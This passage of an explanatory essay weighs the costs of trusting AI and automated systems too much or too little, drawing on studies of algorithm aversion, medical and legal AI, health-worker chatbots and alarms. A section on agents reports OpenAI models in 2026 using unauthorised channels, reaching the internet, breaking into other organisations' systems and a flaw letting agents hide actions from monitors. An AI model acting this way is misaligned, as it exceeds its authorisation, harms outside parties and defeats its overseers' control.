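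Syharat and colleagues have proposed the loop but not tested it. Its parts have some support, since people disclose less when they see a privacy risk and the quality of a model's output depends on its instructions. In an interview study by two of the same researchers, students who gave an AI mentor more context reported more useful answers, but they may have told it more because they already found it useful. Syharat and colleagues expect the loop to be weaker when users are experienced or can easily verify the output. A failure may then lead a user to write a better request instead of giving up.

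Withholding information can still be the right choice. A lawyer who keeps a client's name out of a prompt may get a worse answer, but that may do less harm than a leak. She would be wrong to conclude from the worse answer that the model couldn't have done better.

### Old failures and new versions

All the calculations so far assume that a system stays the same. But software companies often replace their systems, and a failure by an old version is weaker evidence about its successor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found in 2026 that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. Individual products don't necessarily change that often, but someone who rejected the best model available in spring may find different models in the lead by autumn.

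How much an old failure still matters depends on how much the versions have in common. Take the user whose system failed on its first use, leaving a 69 percent chance that it was bad. Suppose each new version has a 50 percent chance of being, in effect, a new system, with the usual 10 percent chance of being bad, and otherwise behaves exactly like the old one. After *n* new versions, the chance that the current one is bad is

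10% + 59% × 0.5^*n*

The chance that the system is bad is about 39 percent after one new version, 25 percent after two and 17 percent after three. If *L* is 20*g* and she has another 200 tasks to do, trying a system under the one-failure rule is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 46 percent. So she should try again as soon as the first new version comes out, even though she was right to quit the old one. If a new version has only a 20 percent chance of being a new system in this sense, she should wait for the third.

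Old successes become less informative in the same way. An update can break something that used to work, so a user who has relied on a program for a year shouldn't assume that the next version is equally good. The argument supports testing a program again after a major update, whether the user's last impression was good or bad. It doesn't justify quitting for good, because a user who does that won't respond to any later change in the system.

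### How to stay cautious and try again

After a failure, a user can protect herself and still learn about the system by returning to the fallback while keeping the system running in the background. For the next 20 tasks, she acts on her own judgement and checks what the system would have done. She goes back to relying on it if it makes no mistakes, and stops using it if it makes even one.

In the 200-use example, a good system passes this test 82 percent of the time and a bad one about 1 percent of the time. If she tests a system only after its first failure, the average gain is 148.9*g* − 0.7*L*, the same as with probation, minus whatever she loses by running the tests. If *L* is 20*g*, this is 134.9*g*, compared with 67.9*g* for the one-failure rule. There are at most 20 tests, so retrial is better than the one-failure rule as long as she loses less than about 3.3*g* per test. Unlike a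 user who stops paying attention after a probation period, she can repeat the test if the system fails again or a new version comes out.

Software engineers use a similar arrangement, called a circuit breaker, when one program depends on another. After repeated failures, the first program stops sending requests to the second. It waits for a set time, sends a few trial requests and resumes normal use only if they succeed. The wait limits the damage while the fault lasts, and the trial requests keep a temporary fault from ending the connection permanently.

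A less drastic response is to keep using the system but check it more closely. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes checked its advice more. The theory predicts that, if users get correct feedback, they will learn the same amount from a genuine check whatever prompted it. It also implies that people have less reason to check an assistant that is always right, so they may learn less about judging for themselves from it than from one they know makes mistakes. If so, a user who responds to a failure by checking keeps learning about both the system and the task, while one who quits stops learning about the system.

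Trying a system again is useful only if the user gives it a fair chance. Syharat and colleagues recommend "bounded openness", which means withholding sensitive material, such as trade secrets and personal data, while giving the model the goals, limits and examples it needs. An employer can make this easier by approving a place to experiment and explaining how to remove identifying details. A user could also restart with tasks where a mistake would do little harm, although success at easy tasks may not predict success at hard ones.

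Running the machine in the background isn't enough for the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, because she still won't learn what happened to the patients she left untreated. Gurkan advises learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively". A hospital could do this by following up a random tenth of the untreated patients and counting each of them ten times. That would supply the missing evidence without a biopsy for everyone, though it would take time and money. Waiting for symptoms could also harm some of the patients whose illness the doctor and the machine had both missed.

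A short trial can't rule out rare failures. Twenty tests are enough in the example because bad systems fail so often. If a bad system failed 3 percent of the time, it would pass all twenty 54 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure from a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, a user would need about 3,000 tests. If such a failure could kill someone, the user can't safely learn by trying the system again, and has to rely on evidence from many other users or from tests in which nobody can get hurt.

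## Do people's reactions follow the costs?

If people give up on machines because one of the two mistakes is more harmful than the other, their behaviour should change when the harms do. They should rely on a system less when its errors become more harmful than those of the fallback, and more when giving up a good system becomes the worse mistake. They should also be more forgiving when they can check the system quickly and effectively. Raising the stakes of a decision is a poor test of these predictions, because it usually makes the fallback's errors more harmful too.

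### Serious and trivial decisions

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that could use either an algorithm or human experts. Each student considered one of six services. Three could do serious harm if they went wrong: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. For every service, the algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the experts 60 percent. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. A card draw decided whether it did, with seven winning cards out of ten for the algorithm and six out of ten for the experts.

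About 49 percent of the students whose scenario involved a serious service chose the experts, compared with 29 percent of those whose scenario involved a trivial one. Students also rated their scenario's seriousness from 0 to 10, and each extra point lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points.

Choosing the experts reduced a student's expected pay by the same 40 cents in every scenario, but in the story it did more harm when the stakes were high. Over 100 cases, the experts would fail ten more times than the algorithm, and ten more misread scans are worse than ten more disappointing dinners. Although the students' choices may look like caution that grows with the risk of trusting a machine, Filiz and colleagues call this pattern the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people avoid the better option most when avoiding it does the most harm.

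With these success rates, choosing the experts would make sense only if the algorithm's failures were more than 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, times as harmful as theirs. Students might have imagined that a driverless car fails by crashing and a human driver by arriving late. Filiz and colleagues asked how serious each scenario was, but not whether failure would be worse with an algorithm. Unless the students believed something like this, they were reacting to the importance of the decision and ignoring the relative harm of the two kinds of failure, which made their caution self-defeating.

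The six scenarios differed in more than seriousness. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that people are used to computer weather forecasts and have less reason to expect a driverless car to outperform a driver. They also cite conflicting earlier results, including a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the size of the consequences for someone wrongly denied a job or a loan made no difference. None of the students saw the algorithm fail before choosing, so the experiment measured their initial preference, not their reaction to a failure.

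Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, varied the stakes within a single task. They asked 800 people whether they would prefer an algorithm or an art curator to select a picture for them. Half knew they would only have to evaluate the picture, while the others had a one-in-ten chance of receiving a copy. The stakes made no significant difference to their preference. The theory predicts this result when the stakes rise equally for both options, but a one-in-ten chance of an unwanted poster may have been too small a risk to matter.

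People can respond to relative costs when an experimenter states them explicitly. Participants did so in the Zurich experiment by Efferson and colleagues, although that experiment involved no machine.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Where a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm, a user who follows the costs should lose more trust after a miss.

In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported an experiment in which people monitored a system with the help of an automated aid while doing a second task. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made people less responsive to the alarm and also less willing to assume all was well when it was silent, whereas misses seemed to have only the second effect.

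Later researchers disagree about which error reduces trust more. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe false alarms as more harmful because people notice them more. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, cite research in which misses reduce trust more. Both could be right, since a single miss may reduce trust more than a single false alarm, while constant false alarms may reduce it more overall.

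Knocton and colleagues had 70 people look for mines in sonar images with an aid that marked suspicious objects. At one setting, the aid raised 6 false alarms in 50 images without a mine and missed the mine in 11 of the 50 images that had one. At the other, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. Either way, it made 17 errors in 100 images. The researchers told one group how often to expect false alarms and left the other to find out.

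If missing a mine is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the first setting causes 116 units of harm and the second 62, so a navy and its crew should prefer the second. Yet participants trusted the aid about equally at both settings. They may not have known which errors the aid was making, because they received no feedback during the main task. Also, no ship was at risk, and the 10-dollar bonus they hoped to win depended on their detection performance.

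Kim and colleagues did give feedback, and their participants were professionals. Thirty licensed American pharmacists compared images of filled medicine bottles with reference images, and an AI advised them to accept or reject each bottle. In 100 trials, the AI wrongly advised rejecting 16 correctly filled bottles and accepting 2 that contained the wrong drug. After each trial, the pharmacists learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

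Pharmacists lost more trust in the AI when it approved a wrong drug than when it rejected a right one, as the consequences would suggest. A wrong rejection means checking the bottle again, while a wrong approval could poison someone. One pharmacist said, "I feel like AI should be there as a cautionary tool." But the difference was statistically significant only among the 15 pharmacists who also saw a chart of how certain the AI was (*d* = 0.76). Among the 15 without the chart, it was close to zero (*d* = 0.01), although the wrong drug would have been just as dangerous. Kim and colleagues suggest that the chart made some errors look more confident, and people may lose more trust after a confident error. Each person saw only two wrong approvals, always at the same points in the sequence, so the experiment can't settle the matter.

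The pharmacists' trust also changed more after errors than after successes, which Kim and colleagues call a negativity bias. But if a system is right 82 percent of the time, even an accurate running estimate of its reliability would move about 4.6 times as far after a failure as after a success. The trust ratings don't show whether the pharmacists' reactions exceeded that ratio, or whether they changed how they used the advice.

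### Quiz teams with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues observed people who could lose points by trusting an AI or by ignoring it. They organised 24 matches of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, between teams drawn from 23 experienced players. Each team chose two AI agents from a pool of 16, built on older language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one part of the game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earned 10 points and a bonus question worth up to 30 more. A wrong answer lost the team 5 points and shut all its members out of the question. Nobody could check an agent's answer before it interrupted, but a team could mute the agent for the rest of the game. In one match, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked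 to mute it.

Eight of the nine teams scored more on average by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and they achieved 79 percent of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily. Recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute an agent, so teams were responding to the agents' records. The scoring rules never changed, so we can't tell from the matches whether teams would have muted less if wrong interruptions had carried a smaller penalty.

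Teams muted agents too late 73 percent of the time and too early 18 percent of the time, judged by the standard of someone who knew every answer. The early decisions were further off, averaging 9.8 questions too early in a game of 20. Gor and colleagues also say that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, but this doesn't fit their other figures. The early decisions could pull the average forward by only about 1.8 questions (18 percent of 9.8), and the late decisions would push it back. Being late by this standard isn't necessarily a mistake, because a real team has to see an agent fail before it has grounds to mute it.

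For bonus questions, the humans first agreed on an answer and then saw two agents' answers, with explanations and confidence scores. Even a muted agent's suggestions remained visible. The humans could now judge each answer before using it, and they adopted correct ones 94.4 percent of the time. This fits the prediction that distrust fades when checking is easy. However, a wrong bonus answer also carried no penalty beyond the missed points, so ease of checking was not the only difference between the two parts of the game.

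Teams still failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 percent of opportunities, and gave up their own correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7 percent. Both mistakes lost the same ten points, so a difference in penalty can't explain why the first was more common. A better explanation is that people looked for agreement. When one agent repeated the humans' wrong answer, teams failed to switch to the other agent's correct one 64.5 percent of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one switched to it more than 10 percent of the time.

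### Other reasons to drop a machine

One rival explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so any failure comes as a shock. In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, participants who had not yet seen the model perform expected far too much of it. The mine-detection experiment gives some further support, because participants who knew the aid's false alarm rate trusted it more than those who didn't. The aid was equally accurate for both groups and its errors had the same consequences, but the groups had different expectations. Still, people don't always stop trusting a machine after it fails. Logg and colleagues cite research from 1999 in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments to a human's after seeing the system make mistakes.

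Reich and colleagues propose a different reason, that people think machines can't learn from their mistakes. In one study, 200 participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80 percent of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 and the algorithm's at 4.48. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more, 4.99 to 4.62.

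Another study had 300 people choose between the two for a personality assessment, with a possible one-dollar bonus for picking the accurate one. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7 percent chose it. The share rose to 50.5 percent when they read that it was right 80 percent of the time. It reached 66.3 percent when they read that its accuracy had risen from 60 percent over its first three months to 70 percent over its first six and 80 percent over its first year.

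That last result may reflect a reasonable inference from the figures as much as a belief that algorithms learn. If the figures are cumulative and the workload was steady, the algorithm was right 90 percent of the time in the second half of the year. People would have good reason to prefer it to one that had been right 80 percent of the time throughout. Another study, with 200 people, avoids this problem because participants saw no performance record. When the researchers called the program a "machine learning algorithm", 66.7 percent let it judge a work of art in their place, compared with 43.6 percent when they called it an "algorithm". The longer name may also have sounded more modern, but this study is better evidence that believing an algorithm can learn makes people more willing to use it.

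The belief is sometimes right. If nobody updates a program, it will probably make the same error again in the same circumstances, and a user who expects repeated failures has a reason to stop using it. A person who weighs the costs would therefore also care whether a system can learn.

Betrayal aversion is harder to reconcile with costs. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff used the term in 2003 for a strong dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect us. *Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) gives the examples of vaccines that cause disease and air bags that kill. In an experiment described in HealthDay's *Emotions May Sidetrack Use of Safety Devices*, most participants avoided an air bag that was more likely to save their lives because it also had a minuscule chance of killing them.

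The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) recounts a similar choice between two apartments. The one with an older smoke alarm has a 2 percent risk of death by fire, and the one with a newer alarm has a 1.01 percent risk. If the newer alarm itself causes 0.01 percentage points of that risk, someone who prefers the older alarm must think that a death caused by an alarm is at least 100 times as bad as any other death by fire.

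Koehler and Gershoff (2005) argue in *betrayal aversion is reasonable* that avoiding such products may be reasonable. People may care how they are harmed as well as how often. But the five studies in *Safety First?* suggest that much of the aversion comes from an immediate emotional response. The aversion weakened when the product failed to act instead of causing harm directly, when participants chose for someone else, and when they saw the risks displayed visually, even though a visual display doesn't make the death any less bad.

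It is also unclear whether betrayal aversion applies to AI advice. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people are less willing to take a risk when the outcome depends on another person than when it depends on chance, even at the same odds and payoffs. People might see a program as more like chance. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental financial market in which human and algorithmic advisers posed the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made participants less willing to use the human adviser, which cut their earnings by 20 percent, but it didn't affect their use of the algorithm. An earlier version of the research, Kormylo's *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), found that betrayal aversion reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percent and also had no effect on use of the algorithm.

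These results count against betrayal as a general explanation for distrust of algorithms. It could still apply to automation that people think of as a guardian, such as a collision warning system. Between people, aversion to betrayal can be useful. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with betrayal-averse members achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchange. But an owner's aversion to betrayal won't make a smoke alarm work better, though it might lead the manufacturer to behave better.

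### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different way to make people more forgiving of the same failure.

| Explanation | People should be more forgiving if |
|---|---|
| Unequal costs | misplaced distrust becomes the more expensive mistake |
| Expecting perfection | they know the failure rate in advance |
| Believing machines can't learn | they see that the system corrects its mistakes |
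| Betrayal aversion | the system fails to help instead of causing the harm itself |

The second and third changes can't rule out a response to costs, because they may also alter how reliable people think the system is. A more informative test would change the payments but keep the system's record the same. Suppose an algorithm is right 70 percent of the time and a human expert 60 percent, as in the experiment by Filiz and colleagues. Everyone sees the algorithm fail once and then chooses between the two. In one group, participants lose €2 if they choose the algorithm and it fails, or €1 if they choose the expert and the expert fails. In the other group, the experimenters swap the two amounts.

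In the first group, choosing the algorithm loses an average of 60 cents and choosing the expert loses 40. In the second group, the algorithm loses an average of 30 cents and the expert loses 80. People who respond to these costs should choose the expert in the first group and the algorithm in the second. If a failure simply convinces people that the algorithm is broken, they should avoid it in both. A third group could pay a few cents to check the algorithm's answer. If people respond to costs, this option should make them less likely to quit using the algorithm.

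### Why people still trust machines too much

People sometimes trust machines when they shouldn't, which should be rare if they had a general tendency to protect themselves from machines. A ship's crew followed a faulty navigation system for a day, and education experts let unfairly harsh marks stand more often when they thought an AI had given them. In the mine-detection experiment, participants who didn't know the false alarm rate became more likely to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms. People protecting themselves from a bad aid should have learned to discount its alarms. Following the aid also didn't improve their accuracy, which was about 84 percent in their second round without it and 81 or 82 percent with it.

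People who accept a lot of advice don't always trust it too much. Gor and colleagues found that teams with no answer, or with little confidence in their own, adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time. The AI was right in 73.4 percent of these cases, and a team without an answer had nothing to lose by accepting the AI's.

Someone defending the adaptive account could reply that misplaced trust is also a response to consequences, since checking takes effort now, while an undetected error may do harm later or to someone else. This is plausible, but it would need separate evidence of the effort and harm involved. Accepting it would also mean giving up the idea of a general protective bias, because the same person would sometimes be too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough.

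A narrower version of the theory fits this evidence better. People may start out trusting a system and become protective only after they notice a failure, as the quiz team did with Willy Wonka. The timing of their distrust would then depend on which failures they can see. Someone might drop a translation app over one absurd sentence but keep using a medical program because they don't notice that it misses one diagnosis in ten.

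## Uses of AI in which misplaced trust costs more

People who become cautious only after they notice a failure have little protection when failures are hard to see. Unnoticed errors are most dangerous when nobody can undo them and the user had a good alternative to relying on the AI. Chatbots that advise health workers, language models that suggest diagnoses or legal citations, and agents that operate computer systems all seem to carry this risk. In each case, though, distrust can be the more harmful mistake if the alternative is worse or the system is used differently.

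### Health workers advised by a chatbot

India has nearly a million community health workers called Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. They are typically women with a high-school education who help their neighbours with pregnancy, newborn care and vaccination. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) asked 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan to each read four mock conversations with a chatbot and say whether they would follow its advice, which was wrong about half the time. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot sounded neutral, cited what most local ASHAs do, told a story about a fellow ASHA or spoke for the health department.

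On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers accepted 84.7 percent of the correct answers and 58.7 percent of the wrong ones. On questions where official guidance clashed with what families would accept, they followed 61.7 percent of the wrong answers. The chatbot's voice strongly affected whether they accepted wrong answers. The published percentages imply that they accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers in the voice of a friendly storyteller but only 2 of 25 in the voice of the health department, although they accepted about nine in ten of the department's correct answers. Several said the official tone made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. Yet the workers preferred the storyteller in 53 of 61 comparisons.

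These are small numbers, but the workers' readiness to accept wrong answers is consistent with earlier research. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites Okolo and colleagues' finding that ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible.

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that accepting wrong advice is worse than rejecting correct advice. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing. If she accepts a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose and may never find out. One ASHA believed a false claim that a child who misses the measles–rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later, because she assumed the rule was new. A supervisor who noticed this mistake could still arrange the vaccination, whereas a wrong dose can't be taken back once it has been given.

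This argument assumes that existing care is adequate, and the same researchers give reasons to doubt that. They say ASHAs often have limited training, little supervision and slow access to expert advice. One worker said her supervisor was usually a few kilometres away and that she rarely had a phone signal at work, which a WhatsApp chatbot would also need. Another stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. If a worker rejects correct advice to refer a pregnant woman to hospital and has nobody else to ask, the woman goes without the referral, which is the same harm as if the worker had followed wrong advice not to refer her.

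The comparison therefore depends on *h*, the accuracy of the fallback. Suppose there are only two options, such as referring a patient or not, and the fallback is equally likely to be right whether or not the chatbot is. Accepting wrong advice makes things worse only if the fallback would have been right (probability *h*), and rejecting correct advice makes things worse only if the fallback is wrong (probability 1 − *h*). If every wrong decision does equal harm, accepting wrong advice is on average *h*/(1 − *h*) times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. This ratio is 9 when the fallback is right 90 percent of the time and 1.5 when it is right 60 percent of the time.

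The total harm also depends on how often each mistake happens. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time and workers accept and reject its answers at the same rates as they did on the routine questions. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 145 correct ones and accept about 29 wrong ones. Misplaced distrust would do more harm than misplaced trust unless the workers' fallback, whatever they used instead of the chatbot's answer, was right more than about 83 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because workers might reject fewer answers from a chatbot that was nearly always right. The study also didn't measure what workers would have done without a chatbot, so we don't know whether their fallback is right often enough for misplaced trust to do more harm.

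A single case of misplaced distrust does more harm than a single case of misplaced trust when the fallback is right less than half the time. The fallback could be that unreliable when an inexperienced worker faces an unfamiliar emergency and can't reach anyone in time.

### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Doctors usually have a better fallback, but they also find it hard to reject wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did. Half the physicians received suggestions without errors, and the other half received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

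The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. Because the researchers inserted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how good the model was. A better model would make such errors less often, but doctors might be no better at noticing them.

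The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so the 14 points combine the gain from correct suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. If correct advice adds 4 points and wrong advice subtracts 10, a doctor should consult the model only if it is right more than 10/14, or about 71 percent, of the time. With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 4, being right 29 percent of the time is enough.

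*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic study were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. Correct advice raised the chance of a right decision "by a factor of ten". This presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 percent can't increase tenfold. If so, the gain from correct advice was also large.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from trusting AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For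 inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. In practice, a radiologist may not learn of such an error until the patient returns with a more advanced cancer, which may no longer be curable.

Doctors who underuse a model also do worse than they could. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, and about 14 points higher than those who could consult it. Distrust may explain only part of this gap, because some physicians may have asked the model poor questions.

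Their fallback is also far from safe. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. However, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. A specialist who stops using a model after a bad suggestion therefore gives up less than a less experienced doctor who does the same.

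If doctors used the model differently, misplaced distrust could become more harmful than misplaced trust. Suppose a doctor writes down her own diagnosis first and then asks the model which other diseases to rule out. Following a wrong suggestion may lead to an unnecessary blood test, while ignoring a correct one may leave a serious illness untreated. This holds as long as the tests are safe and she doesn't abandon her own diagnosis too easily.

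### Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer can search for precedents herself instead of asking a language model. If she relies on the model, she may cite a case that doesn't exist. The opposing lawyer or the judge may notice the invented case, but only after she has filed it. She can then correct the document, but she can't undo the impression she has made on the court.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 by 4 June 2026. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 as of 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States.

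The database includes only cases that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count doesn't measure how often the practice goes wrong. An article on Social Science Space, written when the total was 719, called that number a drop in the ocean of American litigation and described the sanctions as relatively moderate. In a May 2026 case in Charlotin's database, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over an invented precedent and required the lawyer to take further training and send its order to the client and the bar.

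Specialist legal research tools still hallucinate, even though they look up source documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found they did so 17 to 33 percent of the time. A hallucination can be an invented case or a false description of a real one.

For a lawyer who doesn't check citations, an error rate like that would be a good reason to stop using the tool. Suppose a lawyer spends $100 of her time finding a precedent by hand and never makes mistakes that way. Filing an invented one costs her $2,000 in fines, extra work and lost business. Checking a citation takes $10 of her time and catches 99 percent of inventions, which she then replaces by hand. Her average cost per citation is as follows.

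| Share of citations that are invented | Use the tool without checking | Use the tool and check | Research by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4 | $10 | $100 |
| 2% | $40 | $12 | $100 |
| 17% | $340 | $30 | $100 |
| 33% | $660 | $49 | $100 |
| 80% | $1,600 | $105 | $100 |

If she doesn't check the tool's citations, she should give it up once it invents more than 5 percent of them, but if she does check, she should keep using it until it invents about 76 percent. Finding one invented case is a much better reason to start checking than to go back to doing everything by hand.

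The advantage shrinks if checking is slow. She can look up whether a case exists in a minute or two, but she has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. If a proper check took $80 worth of time, she would do better to research by hand whenever the tool got more than about 17 percent of its citations wrong.

Courts can require checks without banning AI. UNC Law Library reports that Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Charlotin offers an automated citation checker, which TinyApps says is free for three documents a month. Such tools may also make mistakes, but lawyers who can use them have less excuse for filing an invented case.

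Once checking is quick and routine, misplaced distrust does more harm than misplaced trust. In the example, a lawyer who refuses to use a tool that invents a third of its citations spends about $51 more per citation than a colleague who uses it and checks. The loss could be much larger for someone who can't afford a lawyer and would miss a valid argument without the tool. Juliana Warner, whose comments on an Australian case appear in the Social Science Space article, warned that a strict ban might hinder access to justice.

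### Agents that can change real systems

An AI agent can do harm before anyone reads what it has written. In July 2026, several OpenAI models communicated through unauthorised channels during cybersecurity tests, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such intrusions can be hard to notice. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Some of the harm may also be permanent, because a company can repair a damaged server but can't make stolen data private again.

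In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued smaller experiments. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training without internet access on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began.

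OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers could keep using the earlier Astra in the meantime, so they lost only two months of improvements.

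These responses fit the consequences of trusting too much or too little better than the one-failure rule would. OpenAI stopped temporarily, looked for the cause and restarted under tighter limits, much like a software circuit breaker. During the September pause, it also had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. If OpenAI had dismissed the original incident as bad luck, those flaws might have remained.

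The evidence that it was safe to restart is weaker. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether agents could exploit one with more effort. OpenAI also ran these tests itself. It told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

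One can also argue that delay does more harm than the incidents it prevents. A capable model might speed up medical research or find security flaws before criminals do. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their code on other people's computers. If one developer stops while its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and a less careful company may take the lead. Pausing is also expensive. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power used to investigate the July attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

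These arguments are serious against a long pause but much weaker against one of 11 days. Rivals can gain only so much in that time, and most of the benefits of a better model will still arrive, a little later. OpenAI also found the Brotli flaw while testing its defences, so a developer can stop training a model without giving up all security research. During a pause of several years, though, people could die waiting for a treatment that a better model would have helped to find.

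Suppose each day of delay does $10 million of harm. An 11-day pause is then worthwhile if it prevents more than $110 million of expected harm. If an incident would do $1 billion of damage, the pause has to reduce its probability by more than 11 percentage points, but if it would do $10 billion, anything over 1.1 points is enough. People may therefore disagree about whether to pause because they disagree about how large an incident could be or how much risk a pause removes. Each further day of a pause probably removes less risk as engineers fix the easiest flaws, so a developer could be right to stop and also right to restart before it has found every weakness.

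For an ordinary user, misplaced distrust does more harm than misplaced trust when someone can undo whatever the agent does. An office could let an agent reorganise a copy of its files, without access to email or payments, and inspect the result before replacing the originals. A mistake would then waste an hour of the agent's time, while doing the job without the agent might take a person a week. But this works only if the agent can't get out of its restricted environment, and some agents got out of theirs in 2026.

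## Uses of AI in which misplaced distrust costs more

Distrusting a warning system means ignoring its alarms. Someone who ignores a true alarm may lose a building or a life, while someone who responds to a false one usually loses only a few minutes. Here the smoke detector principle is a reason to keep responding even when nearly all the alarms are false, although in other cases it could justify giving up on a faulty machine.

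### Alarms that are usually false

Suppose a detector sounds in 95 percent of cases with a hazard and stays silent in 95 percent of cases without one. If one case in 1,000 contains a hazard, then in 100,000 cases the detector will sound for 95 of the 100 with a hazard and 4,995 of the 99,900 without one. About 98 percent of its 5,090 alarms will be false.

Suppose each response costs 1 unit and prevents the harm, while an ignored hazard costs 1,000. Responding to every alarm costs 5,090 units and prevents 95,000 units of harm, a return of almost 19 to 1. Responding would still be worthwhile if an ignored hazard cost only 54 times as much as a response.

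A user who followed the one-failure rule would very probably abandon this detector after its first alarm. She would be treating a false alarm as evidence of a bad system, even though a good one produces about 53 false alarms for every true one. Designers often choose such a ratio to avoid missing hazards. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the "fail-safe approach".

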